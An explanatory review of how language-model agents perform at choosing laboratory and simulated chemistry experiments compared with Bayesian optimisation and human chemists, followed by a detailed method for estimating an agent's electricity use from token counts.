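The test also has limits. All three models date from 2024, and none could run code to analyse the results. Genes are also a hard case, because a result for one gene is informative about another only if the model has information about how the two are related. In a chemical mixture, by contrast, a chemist can usually learn something about nearby concentrations from a reading at one.

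To remedy this, the researchers had the language model name five promising genes or molecules per round, and ordinary software filled the batch with the nearest neighbours of those five. This approach matched or outperformed the classical methods.

### Simulated catalysts and newer models

Cissé and colleagues got much better results from newer language models on a different kind of problem. The task was to mix up to ten ingredients in water so that a catalyst produced as much hydrogen as possible under light. A statistical model fitted to 1,027 earlier laboratory experiments supplied the outcomes, so the team could repeat each test 20 times. The best possible rate was 28.37 micromoles of hydrogen per hour.

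In the hybrid system BORA, a language model chooses the opening experiments and an optimiser normally chooses the rest. When progress stalls and the optimiser's surrogate model is very uncertain, the language model either proposes its own experiments or picks from the optimiser's candidates. In other runs, the researchers removed the optimiser and let the language model choose every experiment, although it could still run code to analyse the data. Each run had 150 experiments.

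| Method | Experiments per batch | Average best rate | Runs that found the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 10 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation | 10 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 10 | 21.3 | 1 of 20 |
| o3 with Bayesian optimisation | 10 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 10 | 26.2 | 9 of 20 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 1 | 19.1 | 0 of 20 |
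| o3 with Bayesian optimisation | 1 | 24.9 | 2 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 1 | 27.0 | 15 of 20 |

Every hybrid of a language model and an optimiser beat the optimiser alone. OpenAI's o3 alone did slightly better than its hybrid, while GPT-5 alone did worse than its hybrid, mostly because a few of its runs had very poor results. In one hybrid run, GPT-5 concluded early that adding a base was harmful, although the best mixture contains two bases. That run ended at less than half the maximum rate.

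The optimiser's weak start partly explains the gap. Most mixtures of these ingredients produce almost no hydrogen, so its 50 random opening experiments usually gave it very little information. The language models started with relevant chemical knowledge, such as the fact that a base helps one of the ingredients donate electrons. To remove this advantage, the team gave o3 and the optimiser the same 50 opening results. Even so, o3 averaged 24.6 and the optimiser 12.0.

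This still does not prove that o3 learned from the results, since it kept its knowledge of chemistry after the opening. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers gave the o3 hybrid advice they knew to be false, including that dyes would help. The advice slowed the search badly at first, but in 19 of the 20 runs the system at least partly recovered. In one log, after 60 experiments, o3 wrote that dyes were suppressing the reaction, and it stopped using them. In the run that did not recover, it kept adding dyes until the end and then recommended further work on them.

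Cissé and colleagues also tried a simulated game of pétanque, in which each method chose seven settings, such as the angle, speed and spin of the throw. A perfect throw scored 100. Bayesian optimisation averaged 53, the o3 hybrid 98 and o3 alone 99.5. Tiny changes ruin a good throw, so a near miss is little help to an optimiser that assumes similar settings give similar scores, whereas a language model can start from textbook physics.

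These results probably overstate how well the language models perform. The simulations had no measurement noise, and the team used a fairly basic optimiser. The same laboratory had published a paper on this catalyst in 2020, and the models sometimes found it online, though it is less clear that this helped. When the team gave the paper to the GPT-5 hybrid at the start, the average best rate after 25 experiments rose from 7.5 to 18.5. After 150 experiments it was 21.8, compared with 25.1 without the paper, and no run found the best mixture. According to the paper, salt helped only slightly and the original team had dropped it. Later experiments showed that the best mixtures contain salt, but the model tended to follow the paper.

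Advice from the researchers had a similar effect. They told the system to use more than 4 milligrams of the main catalyst, when the best amount was exactly 4. The search started faster, but only two runs found the best mixture, instead of four.

### The Liverpool catalysis experiment

The Liverpool laboratory then compared a language model with its own chemists in a real experiment. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (2026) again looked for a mixture that produces hydrogen under light, this time with 25 possible ingredients. Four were nanoCOFs, tiny particles of a porous organic material that absorbs light, and twelve were inorganic powders that also absorb light. The others were a platinum salt, three electron donors, three surfactants (soap-like molecules), an acid and a base. A mobile robot carried vials in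 batches of 16 between machines that dispensed the ingredients, sealed the vials, lit them and measured the hydrogen.

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose the first 20 batches alone. Its best recipe combined nanoCOF number 2 with platinum, ascorbic acid and the surfactant SDS. By then the best mixtures were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure accurately. The distortion was visible in the raw traces, but the model received only one number per sample and so could not detect it. The team cut the samples' exposure to light from 60 minutes to 15, and the model used three more batches to remeasure its best recipes.

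From that point, with the same 368 results to study, people and model each had ten batches, or 160 experiments. Four people planned the human campaign. The model ran its campaign twice, and the team also repeated the last four batches of the first run with a new prompt. Afterwards, the researchers made the best mixture from each campaign 15 times:

| Who chose the experiments | Average hydrogen production (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
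|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' catalyst was the most active and the most consistent. Its lead over the second run's catalyst is clear, but its lead over the first run's is 9 units with a standard error of about 5, so that difference could be chance. All three catalysts improved on the recipe the model had found before the contest, which averaged 93 in a separate set of five repeats.

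Óptima's developers cite this campaign for the time it saved. Human reasoning took almost 35 person-hours (about 13 minutes per experiment), while the model took about one hour, not counting the time people spent watching and restarting it. Some laboratories would still accept a catalyst that is 7% less active, as in the first run, to save most of a working week. They would be less happy with the 18% loss in the second run, and they could not know in advance which result they would get.

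#### Where the model did not look

The chemists began by listing what the model's 368 experiments had left out. The experiments had tested SDS with only one of the four nanoCOFs, had never combined eight of the twelve inorganic powders with any nanoCOF, and had used at most 2 milligrams of powder out of a permitted 10. The chemists first tested whether SDS would also help the other three nanoCOFs. It did, and nanoCOF number 4 became the basis of their winning recipe. They then increased the amount of platinum until the results stopped improving.

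Their wider search was not especially efficient. They spent half of their first 96 experiments on inorganic powders, which the winning recipe does not contain, but they needed only one of their ideas to work. They tried 88 different recipes, while the model tried 75 in the first run (counting the repeated ending) and 64 in the second.

The prompts may explain some of this, since they included instructions to judge the noise by repeating experiments, and these repeats used up vials. But the model narrowed its search even though the prompts also included instructions to look for substantial improvements and to avoid optimising too narrowly around its current best.

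The team also restarted the model 20 times at two points in the campaign, without running the experiments, to see whether its choices were typical. Before any experiments, only 2 of the 320 recipes it proposed combined nanoCOF 2, platinum, ascorbic acid and SDS. After 23 batches of results, 194 of 320 did. GPT-5.1 therefore responded very strongly to its data, although Yeow and colleagues did not test it with shuffled results. It settled on the first good answer and stayed near it, which is close to the opposite of the problem in the gene experiments.

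The human team also had the advantage of seeing the mixture's appearance change when SDS was added, which the model could not see. That led them to try two related surfactants outside the contest, and both worked about as well as SDS or better. One raised the original recipe from 93 to 108, slightly more than the model's whole second run achieved. Neither surfactant was among the 25 ingredients, so a search limited to that list could not have found them.

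#### The error log

Yeow and colleagues listed the model's mistakes, classing them as major if they affected later experiments and moderate if the model corrected them in the next batch. The first mistake came before any experiment, when the model treated the dissolved platinum salt as pure platinum. Only about 40% of the salt's mass is platinum, so the mixtures contained much less platinum than intended. This mattered because more platinum later turned out to be a large part of the improvement. In the restarts, the model often repeated the error when it attempted the calculation. AutoLabs had made the same kind of mistake with a 1% solution.

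Batch 13 was identical to batch 12 because the tool the model used to analyse its data had failed. Halving the SDS had cut hydrogen production by almost half, but after batch 15 the model wrote that small changes in platinum and SDS made little difference. Correcting this error took four more batches.

The most wasteful mistake came late in the first run. The model had found that 1.25 millilitres of platinum solution worked best with the shorter lighting time. After batch 29 it went back to 0.5 millilitres, the best amount under the old conditions, which affected the last four batches, or 64 of its 160 experiments. The team blamed the limited context and another failure of the analysis tool. They restarted the model from the end of batch 29 with a new prompt, and it made the same mistake in two of the four repeated batches. The repeated batches produced no better recipe. In the second run,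 people watched for such failures and restarted the model at four of the ten batches.

None of these errors would have stopped a robot or set off an alarm. Each produced a valid batch of 16 recipes with a sensible-looking explanation. A few lines of ordinary code could have remedied some of them, by comparing each new batch with the last one or by always putting the best recipe under the current conditions at the top of the model's context.

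### Two further comparisons

Chemists have also compared recipes from people and language models for making the Ruddlesden–Popper family of layered crystals. They tested the recipes in the laboratory and gave both sides the results before a second round. For known materials, the human recipes worked 83% of the time in the first round and 79% in the second, against 75% and 71% for the language models. For materials never made before, the figures were 17% and 22% for people, and 22% and 14% for the models. Each figure has an uncertainty of 6 to 10 percentage points, so neither side was clearly better, and neither clearly improved after receiving the first round's results. Working together, the people and the models found a new compound of barium, platinum and oxygen with a previously unknown type of structure.

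Another test also concerned porous organic materials for splitting water. The researchers evaluated every candidate, so they could see exactly what each method had missed. The language model's knowledge of chemistry sped up the search considerably. The agent and Bayesian optimisation also balanced exploitation and exploration differently, and the researchers suggest combining them. That fits the Liverpool result, where the model exploited one good recipe and left much of the list untested. However, the Liverpool experiment did not include Bayesian optimisation, so it cannot show whether an optimiser would have explored more usefully than the model.

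### Matching the method to the problem

Bayesian optimisation is the better default when a few adjustable numbers describe the problem and most settings give a measurable response, such as when tuning the temperature and flow rates of a reaction that already works. Chemical knowledge adds little there, and an optimiser uses far less energy than an agent. An optimiser is also safer when published work on the topic is thin or likely to mislead.

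A language model helps more when there are many ingredients, most combinations do nothing, and the underlying science is well known. The ten-ingredient catalyst had all three features. The model's advantage over an optimiser is largest at the start, when the optimiser has almost no data, and can shrink or reverse later, as in the runs where the model moved away from salt because of a published paper.

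Some problems are too open-ended for an optimiser to start on. In OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*, the goal was simply to improve the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. GPT-5.4 chose which group of starting materials to work on and suggested adding a mild oxidant. An optimiser could have tuned the amount of oxidant, but only after someone had suggested adding it. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% after two rounds of experiments. People made limited corrections to the plans and helped with the laboratory work.

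For a long campaign, a hybrid of language model and optimiser is a reasonable precaution. The language model can propose the ingredients, their ranges and the opening experiments. The optimiser, which keeps a complete record of the results, can then make the routine choices. Hybrids did not always perform best in the simulations, but GPT-5 was much more reliable with an optimiser than without one. A laboratory that prefers to let the model choose could still reserve a few vials in each batch for untried parts of the search space.

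Any laboratory with a table of past results can also run the shuffled-results test before using any samples. The agent searches the table once with the true results and once with the results scrambled, and the laboratory repeats this enough times to average out luck. If the agent does equally well with both sets of results, the laboratory can ask the model for one list of suggestions at the start and leave the rest to an optimiser.

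## Calculating the energy an agent uses

A laboratory can measure a pipetting robot's electricity use with a power meter, but the language model that directs the robot usually runs on a company's servers elsewhere. The company bills the laboratory for tokens and does not report the electricity used. The laboratory can still estimate the total from the number of tokens the model read and wrote, which the agent's logs record, and an estimate of the energy used per token.

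The usual unit is the watt-hour (Wh). A 10-watt LED bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes, and 1,000 watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill.

### Why agents use more energy than chatbots

A chatbot usually answers a question with one model call, in which the model receives text and writes a reply. An agent needs another call after every tool result, and each call includes the whole context again because the model keeps nothing from the previous call.

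The context is often long from the start. The software developer Simon Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, looked at Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. Its instructions and tool descriptions took up almost 20,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. If a context starts with $s$ tokens and grows by $m$ tokens after each call, then over $K$ calls the model receives a total of

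$$sK + m\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With 20,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more after each call, 25 calls add up to 1.1 million tokens and 50 calls to 3.45 million. Doubling the number of calls roughly triples the input, even though the context is only 118,000 tokens long at the last call.

*Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) reports a measured 32.8% increase in energy use when Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, carried the history from call to call in a six-step run. In longer runs, energy use can grow almost in proportion to the square of the number of steps.

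The agent's energy use would grow even faster if the server processed the whole context again on each call. When a model first processes a piece of text, it calculates a set of numbers for every token, which the server can store in a cache. If the next call begins with the same text, the server retrieves the stored numbers and processes only the new text. This retrieval, called a cache read, uses much less energy per token than processing the text again.

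Writing output takes the most energy per token. A chip can process thousands of input tokens at once, but the model produces output one token at a time, and for each new token the chip must read the stored numbers for the entire context from its memory. The same sentence therefore takes more energy to write at the end of a long campaign than at the beginning, because the context has grown.

### From tokens to watt-hours

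An estimate needs a separate energy factor for each of these three kinds of work:

$$E = (\text{fresh input} \times a) + (\text{cache reads} \times b) + (\text{output} \times c).$$

Couch uses 390 Wh per million tokens for $a$, 39 for $b$ and 1,950 for $c$. These are not measurements. Couch started from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts a typical query to GPT-4o at about 0.3 Wh. For a query with about 100,000 input tokens and 530 output tokens, Epoch's estimate was 40 Wh. To divide the 40 Wh between input and output, Couch assumed that energy follows Anthropic's prices, under which an output token costs five times as much as an input token. With tokens counted in millions,

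$$a = \frac{40}{0.1 + 5 \times 0.00053} \approx 390 \text{ Wh}.$$

The output factor is five times this figure, and the cache factor is a tenth of the same figure because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cache reads.

The assumption about prices is weak, since companies set them for business reasons as well as to cover costs. Couch calls it "pretty silly" and mentions another analysis in which an output token took about 15 times as much computation as an input token. The factors also depend on the length of the context. For a query with 10,000 input tokens, the same method gives about 200 Wh per million input tokens and 990 Wh per million output tokens, roughly half the values Couch chose. Couch used the higher values because the programming sessions often came close to the model's context limit.

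Claude Code logs fresh input and cache reads separately, but some other systems give a single input total that includes both, so the cache reads have to be subtracted before the rest is multiplied by $a$. Claude Code also logs cache writes, which are new text that the server processes and stores for later. Anthropic charges 25% extra for these, so Couch uses 490 Wh per million tokens.

It is easy to count an agent's tokens more than once. Claude Code can spread one reply over several lines of its log and repeat the full token count on each line. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026) that adding up every line inflated the total by a factor of about 2.2. Using identification numbers to count each reply only once avoids this error.

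### The gas-separation campaign

One of Óptima's simulation campaigns makes a good example because its token counts are available. The aim was to find materials that could separate the gases xenon and krypton. The candidates were metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal-containing nodes joined by organic links. Möller and colleagues had Óptima judge each framework by the shape of its pores, which is much quicker to calculate than how the gases would behave inside them.

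Óptima first treated the nodes, links and overall layout as independent choices. This gave 2,800 combinations, of which only 420 could be built. The agent detected the problem, replaced the list with one containing only compatible combinations, and kept the earlier results. It evaluated 80 candidates in all, 65 of them successfully.

The campaign took 162 model calls, with 11.6 million input tokens and 61,300 output tokens. Of the input tokens, 10.7 million were cache reads. With Couch's factors, the calculation is:

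| Kind of work | Tokens (millions) | Wh per million tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 0.9 | 390 | 351 Wh |
| Cache reads | 10.7 | 39 | 417 Wh |
| Output | 0.0613 | 1,950 | 120 Wh |
| Total | | | 888 Wh |

The language models therefore used about 0.9 kWh, as much as a 1,000-watt microwave oven running for 53 minutes. That is 11 Wh for each of the 80 evaluations. In an average call, a model read about 72,000 tokens and wrote fewer than 400, or about 0.5% of the tokens. If the server had processed all the input from scratch, the models would have used 4.6 kWh.

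Dividing by 80 averages the energy over both successful and failed evaluations. Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) proposed a stricter measure, energy per successful goal. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes it as the energy used in all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of goals achieved. If each successful evaluation counts as a goal, the figure rises to about 14 Wh.

The cache factor is the least certain part of this calculation, and it applies to the most tokens. Hausfather varied it from 1% to 25% of the factor for fresh input. Over that range, the gas-separation campaign would have used between 0.5 and 1.5 kWh, or 6 to 19 Wh per evaluation.

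The other two factors are also uncertain. Couch derived them for Anthropic's models from an energy estimate for GPT-4o, whereas Óptima used newer OpenAI models, which may be larger or smaller and may run on more efficient chips. Using Couch's factors for a 10,000-token context would halve the total, but the average context here was much closer to 100,000 tokens. The 0.9 kWh is a rough estimate of a figure that is probably between a few hundred watt-hours and a couple of kilowatt-hours. It excludes the electricity for the pore calculations and the optimiser.

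A laboratory that has only a bill can make a rougher estimate. Couch's own use came to about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, the gas-separation campaign, which cost $11.44, would have used about 0.86 kWh. This is close to the first estimate but does not independently support it, because Couch's factors already assume that energy use scales with price.

Energy per evaluation can also vary widely within one system. Möller and colleagues' simulation campaign on cobalt catalysts used 557 model calls and 56.1 million input tokens for 14 evaluations, eight of which failed. If the share of cache reads was the same as in the gas-separation campaign, the models used about 4.1 kWh, or nearly 300 Wh per evaluation. Much of an agent's energy goes on writing code, investigating failures and talking to the operator, so the number of experiments is not a reliable measure of total energy use.

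### How energy grows with the context

Couch's formula charges the same amount for every token of a given kind, whatever the length of the context. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, worked out how the energy of a single call should grow, by counting the calculations and memory operations that a language model performs. If a call has $F$ fresh input tokens, $T$ input tokens in total and $G$ output tokens, their formula is

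$$E = \theta_1 d^2 L F + \theta_2 dLR\left(TG + \frac{G^2}{2}\right) + (\theta_0 + \theta_3 dL)\,G.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list of numbers with which the model represents each token, $L$ is the number of layers of calculation, and $R$ is smaller for models that store their cache more compactly. The four values of $\theta$ come from fitting the formula to measurements. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the formula becomes

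$$E \approx 0.0178F + 0.0000341\left(TG + \frac{G^2}{2}\right) + 0.0246\,G,$$

with the energy in joules (3,600 joules make one watt-hour). The first term is the cost of processing fresh input. The second is the cost of reading the cache. It contains the product of $T$ and $G$ because the chip reads the whole cache again for every token the model writes. The third is a fixed cost for each output token.

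The team tested the formula on 13 open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They took the measurements on a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most large language models. The tests covered 49 combinations of input and output length, with each length between 64 and 4,096 tokens. The formula's average error was 12%, rising to 13% when the team predicted the energy use of a model they had left out of the fitting.

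They then applied the formula to a typical call by GitHub Copilot's coding agent. A study of that agent's production logs had found a median context of 68,000 tokens, about 63,000 of them from the cache, and a median output of 247 tokens. For comparison, the team took a call with the same output but only 5,000 input tokens. The predictions for Llama 3.1 8B, in joules, were:

| | 5,000 input tokens, none from the cache | 68,000 input tokens, none from the cache | 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 from the cache |
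|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fresh input | 89 | 1,208 | 89 |
| Reading the cache | 43 | 574 | 574 |
| Fixed cost of output | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 138 | 1,788 | 669 |
| Compared with the first column | 1 | 13.0 times | 4.8 times |

Caching saves most of the energy used to process the input, but not the energy used to attend to a long context while generating output, so a 4.8-fold increase in energy use remains.

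Both ratios are predictions for an input about 17 times longer than any the team had measured, and for a model far smaller than those behind leading agents. They also apply to a single call, but an agent makes many. An input of 5,000 tokens is long for a chatbot. The same formula gives only about 21 joules for a chat message with 900 input tokens and a 90-token reply, so the agent's call would use about 32 times as much even with caching.

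The formula also provides a check on the cache factor. In the right-hand column, reading the cache uses about 0.0084 joules per token of context, or 47% of the energy for a fresh input token, well above Hausfather's upper limit of 25%. But the energy for fresh input grows with $d^2$, while the energy for reading the cache grows only with $d$. For a model with a $d$ four times as large, the share would fall to about 12%, close to Couch's 10%. So 10% is plausible for a large model that writes a few hundred tokens per call, but probably too low for one that writes several thousand.

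### Ordinary and long queries

The low energy figures often quoted for chatbots are for much smaller jobs than an agent's. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025; published in *Joule* in 2026) estimates the energy that large models use on busy commercial servers. The Microsoft team divided a server's power by the number of tokens it generates per second, multiplied the result by the number of tokens in the answer, and added an allowance for cooling and other overheads. For example, if a server draws 7 kilowatts and generates 2,000 tokens per second across all its users, each token takes 3.5 joules and a 300-token answer takes 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh. Adding 10% for the building's overheads brings this to 0.32 Wh.

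The real power and speed vary, so the researchers drew 10,000 random combinations from realistic ranges. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, an ordinary query with a median of 300 output tokens used a median of 0.31 Wh, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. A long query, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, used 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much. Models that reason at length before answering often write that many tokens.

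These estimates are lower than many earlier ones because they assume that each server handles many users' requests together, which is called batching. Reading the model's parameters from memory takes a lot of energy, and with batching one reading serves many users. Oviedo and colleagues found that widely quoted figures from tests without such techniques were 4 to 20 times too high for commercial services.

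However, their method does not suit agents with long contexts. It assumes 500 input tokens per query and treats energy as proportional to output, and the team explicitly left out the extra energy used by tool calls and long contexts. Applied to the 61,300 output tokens of the gas-separation campaign, it would give 50 to 60 Wh, well under a tenth of the estimate from Couch's factors. Couch's pessimistic assumptions may explain some of that difference, but the lower estimate is bound to be too low because it ignores the campaign's 11.6 million input tokens.

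### Eight weeks of one person's use

Hausfather applied per-token factors to a much larger log, which covered eight weeks of Claude Code use from the end of May to late July 2026. The 1,138 prompts he typed in that time led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, of which 96% were cache reads and about 0.4% were output.

Hausfather's central estimate was 170 kWh. Three sets of factors, from Couch, the carbon-accounting company Watershed and a tool called claude-carbon, gave estimates between about 70 and 330 kWh. The three methods are not fully independent, because Couch's factors and claude-carbon's both rely on token prices. The central estimate is equivalent to 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. This central figure is roughly 600 times the 0.24 Wh that Google reported in 2025 for a median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot.

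The two kinds of prompt differ greatly in size, though. One of Hausfather's prompts set off 12 model calls on average and used 2.9 million tokens, compared with about a thousand tokens for a typical chat exchange. The estimate is about 12 Wh per call, compared with 5.5 Wh in the gas-separation campaign, where the average context was about a third as long.

Other people's use may be very different. Couch's median session involved 24 calls and 592,000 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh, while Hausfather's involved more than a hundred calls and about ten million tokens and used about 600 Wh. Hausfather works at a technology company, often runs several agents in parallel on large data analyses, and reports using AI more than most people. A laboratory would get a better estimate by counting its own tokens than by using either person's median.

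### Where "62 to 136 times" comes from

Articles about AI and the environment often state that an agent uses 62 to 136 times as much energy as an ordinary AI query. For example, Whittle's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* attributes the range to "a recent study" without naming it or describing its tests.

The figure comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, ran two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, on rented GPUs. They organised the agents in two ways, called Reflexion and LATS. In Reflexion, the model criticises its failed attempts and tries again. In LATS, it explores several branching lines of reasoning. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. For comparison,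 the team measured the energy of single replies in ordinary chatbot conversations.

| Model | Chat reply | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 Wh | 41.5 Wh (131 times; 38% correct) | 22.8 Wh (72 times; 80% correct) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.55 Wh | 348 Wh (136 times; 67% correct) | 158 Wh (62 times; 82% correct) |

The range of 62 to 136 therefore covers only four combinations of model and method on one set of questions. Kim and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each agent its highest accuracy, regardless of energy use. The extra time needed for each gain in accuracy rose rapidly. With Reflexion, one gain of four percentage points took about nine more seconds per question, and a later gain of the same size took 31 times as much extra time. An agent that stopped earlier would have had a much lower ratio.

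The comparison is also between different tasks, since the chat replies did not answer the HotpotQA questions. The study measured only the energy used by the GPUs, without batching. Batching would lower the energy of both the chat replies and the agents, so it probably affects the watt-hours more than the ratio. The study is good evidence that repeated reasoning can use a great deal of energy, but it provides very little evidence about a laboratory agent that spends most of its time waiting for a robot, or one that writes a program to do the routine work.

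### What an energy figure includes

Energy estimates for the same query can differ because they include different equipment. The equipment included is called the measurement boundary. In 2025 Google reported that its median Gemini text prompt used 0.10 Wh if only the chips actively working on prompts were counted, and 0.24 Wh if the total also included the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for heavy demand, and the data centre's cooling and power equipment.

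Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use from 13 sources and recorded which of five components each one included. Of the 132 that give an energy value, the numbers that fully count each component are:

| Component | What it covers | Estimates that fully count it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | The GPUs or similar chips that run the model | 127 |
| Host | The server's other processors, memory and parts | 112 |
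| Facility overhead | Cooling, power conversion and other building loads | 94 |
| Idle capacity | Machines kept ready for busy periods or breakdowns | 1 |
| Embodied energy | Manufacture of the hardware | 0 |

To make the estimates comparable, Bahi converts them to a boundary that includes the whole server and facility overhead but excludes idle machines and manufacturing. If an estimate counts only the accelerators, Bahi multiplies it by 1.72, because accelerators account for 58% of Google's full figure. If it counts the whole server but not facility overhead, Bahi multiplies it by 1.13, a typical allowance for that overhead. Bahi leaves an estimate unchanged if it already matches the boundary or does not state one.

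As a check, Bahi applied the first multiplier to Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh and got 0.17 Wh, well below Google's broader figure of 0.24 Wh. The narrow figure came from unusually busy machines in Google's most efficient data centres, and adjusting for equipment left out of the measurement cannot correct for that. The multiplier is therefore only a rough guide for the GPU-only figures above. It would raise Kim and colleagues' lowest result for an agent from 22.8 to about 39 Wh.

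After conversion, a short chat answer has a middle value of 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. This value is fairly secure, because five estimates for typical commercial chatbots, made in different ways, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. For one task given to an agent, TokWatt lists 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The only source for that entry is Hausfather's result, so the entry can't be used to confirm it. For a session with a coding agent, TokWatt gives 321 Wh, the midpoint between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh.

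Better figures would have to come from the companies that run the models, but few have released any. Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI had published figures per query. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what the figure included or how long such a query is. Mistral's figures covered emissions and water but not energy. Anthropic had published no figures per prompt or per token when Hausfather wrote in August 2026. It also does not disclose where its data centres are, which is needed to convert electricity use into carbon emissions.

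Even Google's figure is for a chat prompt, and no company had published a measurement for an agent built on a leading model. No company had disclosed how much energy a cache read takes either, although cache reads account for almost half of the estimate for the gas-separation campaign. Published figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and Couch's factors are based on an estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

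## Comparing the agent's energy with narrow models and laboratory equipment, and reducing it

Sorting a short text into a category takes a small narrow model about 0.0023 Wh, according to Bahi's TokWatt database. The same database lists 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent, about 65,000 times as much. But the narrow model only returns one label, while the agent reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects its own mistakes. The agent's figure is also Hausfather's estimate, whereas the classification figure comes from measurements of models handling one text at a time. Based on the extremes of both published ranges, the ratio could be anywhere between 18,000 and 260,000.

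Comparing an agent's energy use with a narrow model's is fair only for a job that both can do. For example, a narrow model can sort 65,000 laboratory notes into known categories using about 150 Wh, while an agent that read every note itself would use far more. The narrow model cannot do this until someone has chosen the categories. In a laboratory, an agent usually directs narrow tools instead of replacing them, so the total energy use includes both, and the agent's share depends on how much the tools use.

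### Simulations and optimisers

Many chemistry simulations use density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's properties from the distribution of its electrons. DFT has a basic version and a slower "hybrid" version that is usually more accurate. *The carbon cost of materials discovery* (Walker and Butler, 2025) compared the processor energy used by both versions, and by narrow models trained to predict the same properties, when screening materials for solar cells. One prediction by a narrow model used 0.0019 Wh. A basic DFT calculation used roughly 4 Wh, about 2,000 times as much, and a hybrid calculation used about ten times as much as a basic one.

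Möller and colleagues report that Óptima's phosphine campaign ran 48 quantum-chemistry calculations and that its language models read 6.18 million tokens and wrote 50,400. If the cache supplied the same share of the input as in the gas-separation campaign, Couch's factors imply that the language models added about 0.5 kWh, or 11 Wh per calculation. That is nearly three times the energy of a basic calculation in Walker and Butler's study, but less than a third of the energy of a hybrid one. Walker and Butler modelled crystals and Óptima modelled single molecules, so the comparison is only rough.

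Many simulations are much larger. *The carbon cost of a PhD in solar cell materials* (2022) lists 1,126 computing jobs, mostly DFT, that a doctoral student ran in one year. The jobs used 2,431 kWh in total, or 2.2 kWh each on average. An agent that spent 11 Wh on each job would have added 0.5% to that total. *Go Green* (2024) reports a single high-accuracy calculation that ran for almost six days and used 42 kWh. In the gas-separation campaign, by contrast, the pore calculations were so simple that the language models probably used most of the energy.

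The energy use of optimisers varies just as widely. In *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization*, Plat, Saves and colleagues (2026) measured complete runs on a standard engineering problem, the search for the lightest ten-bar frame that can carry a given load. Their surrogate was a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers. With settings based on earlier work, runs used an average of 6.5 kWh, about seven times the estimate for the language models in the gas-separation campaign. They then used a second optimiser to look for settings that would reduce both the energy use and the weight of the frame. With one of the resulting combinations, a run used 0.6 kWh and found a frame 39% lighter. The search for settings took 30 complete runs, so it saves energy overall only if someone reuses them many times.

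An ordinary Gaussian process uses much less energy. Its most demanding step takes about $n^3/3$ multiplications for $n$ past results, or 170,000 for 80 results, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The software repeats this step while it adjusts the model. Even at a generous ten seconds per suggestion on a computer drawing 100 watts, 80 suggestions would use 22 Wh, a fortieth of the estimate for the gas-separation campaign's language models.

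### Sharing the energy of training

These figures leave out the energy used to train the models. If training uses $T$ and each prediction uses $e$, the energy per prediction over $N$ predictions is

$$e + \frac{T}{N}.$$

Training one of Walker and Butler's models used about 0.32 kWh, as much energy as 170,000 predictions. Spread over 1,000 predictions, training adds 0.32 Wh to each, far more than the prediction itself uses, but over 170,000 it only doubles the energy per prediction. Training uses about as much energy as 85 basic DFT calculations, so the model saves energy once it replaces more than about that many.

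Generating the training data can take much more energy than training the model. Walker and Butler used existing DFT results for almost 5,000 materials. Running even one hybrid calculation for each material would take around 180 kWh, over 500 times the energy used to train the model. A laboratory that can reuse public data avoids this, but one working on an unusual material may have to generate its own.

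The same problem affects machine-learned interatomic potentials, narrow models that predict the forces between atoms so that a simulation can follow their motion without a new DFT calculation at every step. In a study of a silicon surface, *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports about 3,060 GPU hours for the DFT calculations that supplied the training data, compared with 60 for choosing the structures and training the models. Training can also require substantial computation. In *Synthetic pre-training for neural-network interatomic potentials* (2023), training took about 590 hours on one GPU, or 177 kWh if the chip ran at full power throughout.

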